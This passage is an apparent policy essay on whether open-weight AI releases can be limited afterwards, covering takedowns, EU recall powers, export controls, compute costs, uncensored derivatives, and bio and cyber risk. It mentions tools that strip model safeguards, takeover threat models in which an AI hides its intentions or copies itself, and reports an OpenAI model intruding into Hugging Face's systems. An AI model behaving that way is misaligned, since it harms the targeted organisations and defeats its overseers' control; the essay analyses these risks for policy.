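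A reviewer may also come to serve the companies it reviews. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the unpublished US rules favour the large companies that have read them. The government largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules. Companies that sell hosted access would also profit from strict rules on open weights, whatever their views on safety. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that secrecy also hurts customers, who cannot know which tests a model passed or what counted as a pass.

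A reviewer also gives the government power over developers. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, including restrictions on speech. This worry became more concrete in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and noted that the government was already in conflict with the company.

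These are objections to secret and unlimited review more than to review itself. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made the framework mandatory without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress. Such an act could also limit the reviewer's power by requiring published thresholds, letting a developer go ahead if the reviewer missed a deadline, and allowing appeals to a court. The reviewer could keep dangerous test questions secret while publishing the score that blocks a release. The law could also limit reviews to models that are clearly more capable than those already available to download, which would spare most small developers.

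But no national reviewer can cover every developer. If one reviewer decides for three of the five developers and the other two decide for themselves, the chance that a dangerous model gets out falls from 41% to 27%. With one reviewer for all five, it would be 10%. MacCarthy suggests making review a condition of selling any model in the United States, and using that condition as leverage in safety talks with China. That could persuade companies that want American customers to accept review, but a developer that gives its weights away would lose less by refusing.

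## What can still limit a model after its weights are public

Some developers will publish weights without asking anyone, and some models that pass a review will turn out to be dangerous. If nothing could be done about a model after release, the only reliable time to stop a dangerous one would be before its weights were published. Critics of this view point out that hosting sites can remove files, governments can pressure companies, large models need expensive hardware, and most models soon fall out of use.

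None of these limits deletes every copy, and no serious critic appears to claim that anything could. MacCarthy wants governments to ban models that fail a safety review, but expects a ban to drive them underground. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory called for the withdrawal of an image generator that people used to make child abuse images. Fortune (2023) described the aim as clearing it from everywhere except the internet's darkest corners.

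A limit can still help if it reduces the number of people able to use the model. Suppose half of the harm from a dangerous model happens before anyone reacts, and removing the model from the main sites prevents half of the rest. Total harm then falls by a quarter. But in the worked example of the release decision, harm would have to fall by 70% for publishing at once to be as good as waiting, and no later limit can achieve that if half of the harm has already happened.

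### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. Its training data came from a collection that included images of child sexual abuse, and people used the model to make more such images. Runway removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024. It had been the site's most popular image generator, with more than 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

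The article's writers, self-described AI safety experts, had been asking Hugging Face why it hosted the model, and they thought their questions had probably led to its removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining.

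Copies remained available in several places. Civitai, another site for sharing image models, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives, and said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. A new account for old Stable Diffusion models was offering a copy on Hugging Face itself by September 7. In *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the user ZXC172 describes another copy as an archival re-upload.

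Hugging Face listed 3.77 million downloads for the copy on the new account, and 2.36 million in a later listing. The counter covers about a month, so downloads seem to have fallen from the original 6 million by more than a third at the first listing and by about 60% at the second. Newer image generators would have drawn people away in any case, and automated systems account for many downloads, so nobody can say how much of the fall the removal caused.

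The case shows what happens when the original publisher withdraws a model and the hosting site leaves other people's copies alone. It is weak evidence of what a determined site could achieve. Hugging Face had earlier considered stronger action against the same model. It flagged Runway's page and reserved the option of disabling it in a discussion, headed *Legal issue(s)*, about a dispute over who owned the rights.

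### How far hosting sites can go

Hosting sites can remove a model quickly when they want to. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes a model file that gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face removed the file within two days of the researchers' report. But such malware is an easy case, since hardly anyone who knows what the file does wants to keep it.

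Users resist a removal more when they value what the site is removing, and advance notice gives them time to make copies. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove models designed to produce images of real people, and it gave the uploaders a short time before the removal. 404 Media found that hundreds of users had gathered in an online chat group to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, some with software that moved them in batches.

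The episode also shows that companies other than the hosting site have influence. Payment processors prompted Civitai's change of policy. OctoML, which supplied the computing power for Civitai's image generation, had already stopped doing business with the site after reports of possible child abuse images, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

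Language models without safeguards spread in a similar way. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users made 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 per original, which run more easily on ordinary computers. These copies remain if Hugging Face removes the original.

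The people who make the copies are a more promising target, because three accounts produced 52% of them. One of the three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that further copies of those models persist elsewhere. Much of this copying is semi-automated, so a new account could probably take it over.

Copies on other sites also limit what one platform's enforcement can achieve. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found that 33% of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other large platforms. They also note that Hugging Face acts against such models only when users report them. More active enforcement could therefore make these models harder to find, at least for people who search only the best-known sites.

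### What a recall could mean

European law can require a company to act. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measures from the provider of a general-purpose model:

- steps to comply with the provider's legal duties
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

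Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A company that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers outside the EU whose models pose a systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if they publish the weights.

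The EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not separately for models. Withdrawal means trying to prevent a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall means trying to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use.

A developer can withdraw published weights by closing its own download page and asking hosting sites to do the same. Recall is harder to apply, because a person who sends back a file can keep a copy. The developer could instead tell known business users to stop running the model, ask cloud companies to stop offering it, and publish a safer replacement. Because the definition of recall refers to what a measure aims to achieve, a developer could arguably comply without tracking down every copy.

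Recalls of ordinary products are incomplete too, but the owner of a faulty heater has a good reason to return it, while someone who downloaded a model to commit fraud would want to keep it. A recall under Article 93 would therefore work best against accidental harm, such as bad medical advice from a model that hospitals use in good faith. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have tried to recall downloaded weights.

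### Licences and export controls

A licence gives a developer some influence over companies that want to stay within the law. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) describes Meta's licence for Llama 3, which rules out commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbids anyone to train other models on Llama 3's output. Large companies have lawyers who read such terms, and they have assets that a court could seize.

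Licences can limit how a model is used, but users often ignore their terms. Lin and colleagues traced 52 web applications to 98 open models without safeguards, and found that the applications broke the licence terms of at least a quarter of those models. Many developers also give up this control from the start. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use and has no clause for withdrawing permission later.

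Export controls have the force of law, but Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that they have historically worked far less well for software and data than for physical goods. A January 2025 US rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not weights that a developer had already published, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The government abandoned the rule a few months later.

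Such controls can take a hosted model offline, as happened to two Anthropic models in June 2026. As Khawam explains, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use them. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and advertised it as a model that any company could run on its own hardware, regardless of borders. A similar order could not have switched off downloaded copies of GLM-5.2.

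Governments could still act against companies that run open-weight models for others. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out that the reasoning behind the June order could extend to any company that sells AI through the cloud, especially those selling tools for finding software flaws. An American cloud provider might then need a licence to offer GLM-5.3 to foreign customers, even though Z.ai made the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls as costly and ineffective, but it also says policymakers should pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

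MacCarthy makes the broadest case for this approach. Most people get open-weight models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban could apply to all these companies. Governments ban guns and copyright infringement even though some people break those laws. The AI reporter Tony Peng objects that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files anyway. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities and sees international cooperation as the remedy.

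Both are partly right, because a ban would stop some users but not others. Most banks, hospitals and software companies would not use a banned model that tends to damage other people's systems, which would prevent many accidents. The ban would also inconvenience casual misusers, but a criminal group could still download the model from a foreign site and run it on its own machines. A ban would burden everyone else, too. Just Security warns that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access.

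### The cost of running a large model

Far more people can download a large model than can run it. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated in the Interconnects article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model of that scale would need roughly 100 Nvidia H100 processors, at about $10,000 a day, and might still run slowly.

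This was a rough guess that assumed 8 trillion parameters, because Lambert did not know how large Mythos was. Lambert warned against basing policy on the figure, and concluded that such a model would give the best attackers better tools without putting a weapon in the hands of every teenager with an internet connection.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it, which depends on resourcing, technical usability and utility. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run or adapt the model. Technical usability concerns how much skill this takes, which a good interface can greatly reduce. Utility is how well the model and its documentation serve the user's purpose.

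By their early 2025 figures, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on your own hardware required at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. DeepSeek v3 required eight of a newer processor, which cost about $256,000.

Renting is much cheaper for short jobs. Lambert's estimate works out to about $100 per processor per day. The table applies that price to other models, although real prices vary and some models need more expensive processors.

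| Model | Processors | Rough rental cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-scale model, on Lambert's guess | 100 | $10,000 |
| Kimi K3, on its developer's recommendation | 64 | $6,400 |
| GLM-5.3, at one byte per parameter | 12 | $1,200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at one byte per parameter | 8 | $800 |
| A small version of DeepSeek R1, with 8 billion parameters | A personal computer | Almost nothing |

GLM-5.3 needs about 900 gigabytes of memory, based on one byte for each of its 753 billion parameters plus the extra fifth that Solaiman and colleagues allow for working memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 12 are enough. The same calculation gives 120 H100s for a model with 8 trillion parameters, close to Lambert's guess.

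Lambert's estimate was therefore reasonable for a model of that size, but a smaller open-weight model could also be dangerous. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters but matched a leading closed model at finding known software flaws. A month of continuous use would cost about $36,000, which a successful ransomware gang could afford but most teenagers could not.

People can also shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, or by training a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Both usually reduce performance somewhat. Solaiman and colleagues note that distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 did relatively well, and that the smaller ones could run on a personal computer. Of the repositories that 10a Labs collected, 41% were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which suit laptops and home graphics processors. But hardware remains a barrier for tasks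 that only the largest models can do.

A cloud company that rents hardware to an attacker has their account and payment details on record, and can cut them off. An attacker who buys hardware avoids this but has to pay far more at the start. The price of hardware therefore pushes less wealthy attackers towards cloud companies that could stop them, provided those companies check what their customers are doing.

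The skill barrier has fallen faster. Removing a model's safeguards once took some knowledge of how language models work, but since late 2025 a free tool has let people do it with a single command. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months afterwards.

Running the models has become easier too. Ollama, a program that runs models on a user's own computer, can install one with a single command. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new models and coincided with improvements to Ollama, which suggests that the difficulty of running models had limited their use more than a shortage of models had.

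### Models that fall out of use

Most published models attract little attention, and that attention soon fades. Choksi and colleagues collected data on 1,122,334 models posted on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024. Only 8.5% had received any comments or proposed changes. Among those, activity lasted about 43 days on average and usually fell sharply within the first 50 days. Larger communities tended to decline more steeply.

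People had moved on to newer models. They were still interested in AI, since total activity on the site grew enormously over the same period. A dangerous model could therefore lose most of its users within months, without anyone withdrawing it, if a better one appeared.

However, Choksi and colleagues measured public discussion, and people can run a model for years without commenting on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had 6 million downloads in a month when it was almost two years old. Miqu, a model leaked from the French company Mistral without a licence, had one of the ten most lasting communities.

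Developers also rarely improve the weights of an old model, because they would rather use their computing power on a new one. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites research that found changes to weights become less common later in a model's life, compared with changes to documentation and settings. An old model's flaws are therefore likely to remain for the people who keep using it.

A determined person can still misuse a model after most people have stopped using it, because they need only one working copy and no community of users. A model that could help with a crime in 2026 can still do so in 2030, unless defences have improved. A misuser may even prefer an old model if others have already worked out how to remove its safeguards.

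Suppose a model has a million users, including 100 who misuse it. Over a year, 95% of the ordinary users switch to something better, but only 20% of the misusers do. That leaves about 50,000 users, including 80 misusers, so total use has fallen by about 95% but misuse by only 20%. Harm from ordinary people trusting bad advice would also have fallen by about 95%.

Even when misusers do switch, they usually choose a more capable model. Harm falls only if the new model is also harder to misuse.

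### Which derivatives people choose

Users decide which versions of a published model spread. People post modified versions, others download them or build on them, and the versions people like lead to more new versions. This is a form of deployment-based selection that no one controls. Each person chooses only for themselves, and rejected versions remain available.

Users' choices between versions of a model can favour better behaviour. A company that wants a customer service assistant has good reason to avoid one that insults people, and a hospital will look for one that makes fewer mistakes. But users who find refusals annoying will look for a version without them. Many of them mean no harm. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications built on uncensored models, and 37% of these were general chatbots. It classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. It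 used a language model for the classification, and nobody checked the results against human judgements.

Some uncensored models spread well. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, compared with an average of 2.4. 10a Labs also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which uncensored models complied with 74% of unsafe requests.

Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models among the 17,104 they examined, but this does not show that most derivatives lack safeguards. They built their collection outwards from known uncensored models and datasets, so it does not represent Hugging Face as a whole. They also counted models that never had safeguards, including one from Mistral with more than 19 million downloads. People who chose that model were not necessarily rejecting a safer version.

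10a Labs found 12,360 repositories connected with removing safeguards, about 1% of the number of models Choksi and colleagues had counted on Hugging Face by the end of 2024, and the site has grown since. Uncensored versions therefore seem to be a small minority of the models available, although the search will have missed some. Their share of use could be much larger or smaller, because fewer than 1% of models account for most downloads.

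None of these studies shows whether users' choices make models safer or more dangerous overall. To find out, researchers could run the same safety tests on all derivatives of one popular model and see whether the ones that score better gain or lose users over time. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

The limited evidence suggests that convenience strongly affects which models developers use. Dolphin, a family of uncensored models, powered 30% of the applications in 10a Labs' study, mainly because Ollama offered it in its own catalogue. Catalogues could probably change what many ordinary developers use by offering safer models instead. Recommendations alone may have less effect. Hugging Face had encouraged people to use a safer version of Stable Diffusion, but version 1.5 remained its most popular image generator.

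## Whether society can respond after release

Hosting sites, cloud companies and hardware prices limit how many people run a published model. Society can also limit the damage those people do. Software companies can repair flaws, DNA suppliers can screen orders, and governments can pass laws once they see harm. If such responses come in time, they can prevent a disaster after release, even though nobody can recall the weights. This possibility is the strongest objection to relying on checks before publication.

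Other critics argue that the drawbacks of withholding weights are too great. They could be right even if release is the last good chance to prevent harm, so their arguments are relevant to the decision to publish but do not weaken that premise.

### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander's August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, argues for waiting. He says the public resists paying to prepare for a disaster but reacts strongly after one, as it did after the September 11 attacks and COVID. He thinks campaigning for early restrictions uses up a lot of political goodwill and will probably fail, so it is worth doing only if the first serious harm would come too late to serve as a warning.

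By that rule, Alexander would not try to ban open weights now over hacking or bioterrorism. If criminals used an open-weight model to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. AI would also make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and the first few deaths would prompt a ban. Alexander makes an exception for AI takeover, because a superintelligent AI that meant to seize power would hide its intentions until it could succeed, and the research needed to prepare could take years.

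A ban after the first harm would stop later releases, but the model used to cause it would still be in circulation. Alexander's argument therefore works best if nobody has published a model capable of the worst harm before the first attack. If a public model can already be used to do much more damage than anyone has done with it, only defences and limits on its use can reduce further harm.

Alexander also raises a counterargument: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short period when AI is only mildly helpful. A simple formula shows how much this matters. If attempts happen at random, r times a year on average, and the period lasts t years, then

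chance of no attempt in that period = e^(−rt).

With an average of one attempt every two years and a period of one year, the chance of no warning is 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the chance of no warning would fall to 22%. The real chance would be somewhat higher, because investigators also have to discover that the attacker used AI.

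Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, is much more hostile to open weights but agrees that smaller disasters caused by people would probably come before any loss of control. Mowshowitz doubts that governments would respond seriously until people had been badly hurt, and cites the weak reaction to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### What happened with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks happen every day, so warning signs are unlikely to be missed for lack of attempts. Autumn 2026 was an early test of whether people notice growing harm and respond.

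By September 16, less than three weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks that used previously unknown flaws. He suggests in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that criminals were still succeeding with years-old flaws and did not need to look for new ones. A few weeks later, Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

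A run of critical vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reports that emergency responders were under strain and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. Lambert treats the Binance case as weak evidence of a new kind of harm because cryptocurrency companies have a long history of such thefts. Lambert largely stands by the earlier judgement, but is nervous about it and accepts that "fine" understates the disruption for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period.

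These events partly support Alexander. The danger became visible, and companies rushed to repair their software before anything collapsed. But Lambert does not show how much open-weight models contributed, and the US government has not imposed the ban that Alexander expects after a serious attack. Sanabria's explanation also suggests that the warning can come late, because criminals who are doing well with old methods may not use a new capability for months. A quiet period after a release is therefore poor evidence that the model is harmless.

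### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so defenders with access to a leading closed model can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "preparation time".

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that did equally well. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) makes this comparison with Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to cybersecurity alone. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks. Lyptus Research measures how long hacking tasks would take a person and finds the longest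 ones that models can handle, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The US government's CAISI and the British institute run their own tests.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
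| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Mixed abilities | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A long attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
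| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Most of the differences probably come from what each group tested. Developers can train models towards public benchmarks, which may explain why open-weight models look further behind on private ones. AISI's simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, so it requires more sustained planning than the short tasks. But it has no active defenders, which makes it easier than attacking a well-protected company. Barry used different tests for the later estimate for GLM-5.3, so that estimate does not show that the gap has widened since July.

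These figures don't predict when open-weight models will match today's best closed ones. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, and AISI cautions that open-weight developers may not repeat the recent jumps at the same speed. If they do, defenders have little time. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported on December 2 that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one could do the same by mid-2027.

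Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by spending more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The task length that models could handle was doubling every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress, which is longer than the whole lag. That result is for a closed model, but AISI found that open-weight models were much cheaper to run. One long attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. However, V4-Pro got less far, and more attempts would not necessarily have got it past the steps where it failed.

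The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), believes that an open-weight model from 2025 could already break into most networks if someone built good tools around it. This is an expert's opinion, not an experimental result, but if he is right, the lag in test scores gives defenders much less protection than it seems to.

### Whether defenders can use the time

Defenders can do a lot with early access to a closed model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after gaining access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

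A software fix protects users only after they install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix because some people are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). Attackers can also learn where the flaw was from the fix itself. In a controlled test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped (Lee, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, 2026).

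Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get someone to visit a malicious website, so a working exploit is only one step towards doing harm. Still, the result shows that defenders have to get published fixes to users sooner, as well as find flaws faster. The programmer jyn reaches the same conclusion in *a year to fix security*, arguing that AI can find and repair flaws in the time available but that deploying the repairs is the hard part.

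Suppose an organisation takes six months to find a flaw, one month to repair it and five months to install the repair everywhere. If AI cuts the first two steps from seven months to one, the total falls from twelve months to six. That is about as long as the lag, and installation takes up five of those six months. A browser can update itself, but a hospital may have to test every change to old equipment that it cannot switch off.

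Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face's security team used GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the systems that stopped that attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, considers this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

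The Hugging Face case does not show that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone gets the model. Mozilla made its repairs with a closed model, before attackers had anything comparable to download.

Society can therefore respond to many cyberattacks after a model's release, which weakens the premise. The response is much less reliable for organisations that take longer than the lag to install patches.

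### Why biological attacks are harder

Alexander is reassured by how incompetent most bioterrorists are. The median death toll among the attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents is zero, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread well enough to kill huge numbers of people. An early AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one.

The median death toll barely reflects the rare attack that starts a pandemic, which could account for most of the expected deaths. If 99 attacks killed nobody and the hundredth killed a million people, the median would be zero and the average would be 10,000. The first attack to get the public's attention could also be the one that starts a pandemic.

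Biological defences are also slow. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter on open weights, Dario Amodei worries that capable models could help people use widely available materials to turn viruses into weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month lag gives a software company time to fix a great deal, but it is too short to develop, manufacture and distribute a new vaccine.

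Some biological defences can be put in place before an attack. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) thinks that much better screening of DNA orders, including checks on buyers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. It would work less well against models that can help with advanced weapons research. Release would matter less if governments introduced such screening before developers published dangerous models. If governments waited until after a pandemic, the screening would come too late to save the people who died in it.

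### One hundred thousand expected deaths a year

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also tries to weigh the deaths that open-weight models might cause against those they might prevent. In June 2025, Greenblatt considered models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and estimated that publishing them would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most years might bring few or no such deaths, but a small chance of a pandemic would make the average high.

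Greenblatt compares this with a world in which nobody publishes models at that level and closed models have good safeguards. He starts from COVID's death toll of about 30 million and assumes that open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics deadlier than COVID. The result also depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows, and on whether a well-publicised attack would inspire others.

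A commenter, Vasco Grilo, estimated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already cause about 2.36 million expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate would add about 4% to that. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the added deaths would amount to $100 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights are that large.

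Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that publishing these models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside AI companies could use the weights to study how to keep AI under control, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If publishing reduced that toll by one part in 16,000, it would offset a year of the estimated harm.

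This conclusion is fragile. By the same arithmetic, if publishing instead raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, it would double the expected harm. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the answer depends mainly on a judgement about whether open weights make takeover more or less likely. Greenblatt acknowledges that outsiders could also use open weights to make AI more powerful, and that the benefits of publishing would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

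Greenblatt does not recommend publishing such models, and says a company that did so on its own would be taking an aggressive step. But Greenblatt advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against publication at this level, because that would hurt them politically and might stop something useful. At the least, companies that publish such models should filter out virology data, which might cut the risk by a half to two-thirds. Greenblatt estimates that this would still leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

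Greenblatt thinks open weights will probably become harmful once models can do any of three things:

- significantly speed up AI research, for example by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast
- copy themselves to new computers, keep themselves running and adapt without human help
- significantly speed up research into new biological weapons, though Greenblatt is less certain about this one.

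Open-weight models have improved considerably since June 2025, so these limits now matter more than the verdict on models at that earlier level. Greenblatt weighs the expected deaths against what would be lost by withholding weights, but he doesn't dispute that release is irreversible. The expected deaths are high partly because nobody could withdraw the models after the first attack.

### Loss of control

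Alexander's exception for takeover seems right for an AI that can plan and conceal an attack. But people could still get a warning from a less capable AI that gets out of control clumsily. The intruder at Hugging Face was an OpenAI model, as Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model, according to a reporter's notes that Mowshowitz quotes.

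OpenAI could deactivate the model because the company controlled it. In July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency. Mowshowitz supports the bill but points out that open-weight models cannot have such a switch.

Alexander hopes the lag would help here too. If developers had made the leading closed models safe, those models would be more capable than a dangerous open-weight model and would have about six months to warn people about it and help them prepare. But Alexander says nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend. If the leading closed models are also unsafe, people can't trust them to help with defense, even with a six-month lead. The case for responding after release is therefore weakest for loss of control,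 and the premise is strongest there.

### Whether closed models are any easier to reverse

The July open letter argues instead that keeping models closed is not safe either. Axios reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign behind the letter. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open weights. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by August 3, according to Microsoft.

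The signatories accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

Theft is the clearest way a closed model can become impossible to recall, because a developer cannot get stolen weights back any more than published ones. But if the chance of theft is 5%, the developer will probably keep control of the weights, whereas publishing them makes losing control certain. A thief may also keep the model private, since sharing it would help rivals and attract investigators. Theft would more seriously undermine the premise that closed models can be recalled if attackers could steal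 most leading models within a few months, because keeping weights private would then mainly delay the best-resourced attackers.

Distillation can also spread a hosted model's abilities, because the host cannot take back answers that a competitor has already collected for training. Amodei says that large-scale copying of this kind can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Hosting is therefore less reversible than it looks. It still differs from publishing, because the developer can end access to the original and the imitation is usually weaker.

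Dependence on a few suppliers can also be hard to undo. Companies that build their products around one hosted model may struggle to switch. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, argued in April that nobody should have to rely on one private company to judge the security of international infrastructure. This dependence is a serious drawback of keeping models closed, but it doesn't show that people could contain a dangerous open-weight model after release.

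Amodei agrees with much of the letter but rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions case by case. That is better than assuming either answer, though testing a model can show only part of how well hospitals and software companies will cope with it.

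Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, warns that self-interest influences both sides of the debate. Open models threaten the business of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia gains if many companies train and run models on its chips. Interconnects and Hugging Face also signed the letter. Artzi adds that someone harmed by a hosted model has a company to hold responsible, as Hugging Face did after the break-in. If an attacker anonymously runs a copy of an open-weight model, the victim may have nobody to pursue.

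### Bans can be hard to undo as well

In April, Lambert argued that a country that banned open models in general would "likely irrevocably" end its influence over the technology, because developers elsewhere would continue the work and become its centre. A government can repeal a ban quickly, but it can't quickly bring back researchers who have left or persuade companies to abandon the foreign models they have adopted. Lambert offers no evidence that the loss would be permanent, and a country with plenty of computing power and skilled engineers could probably recover some of its influence.

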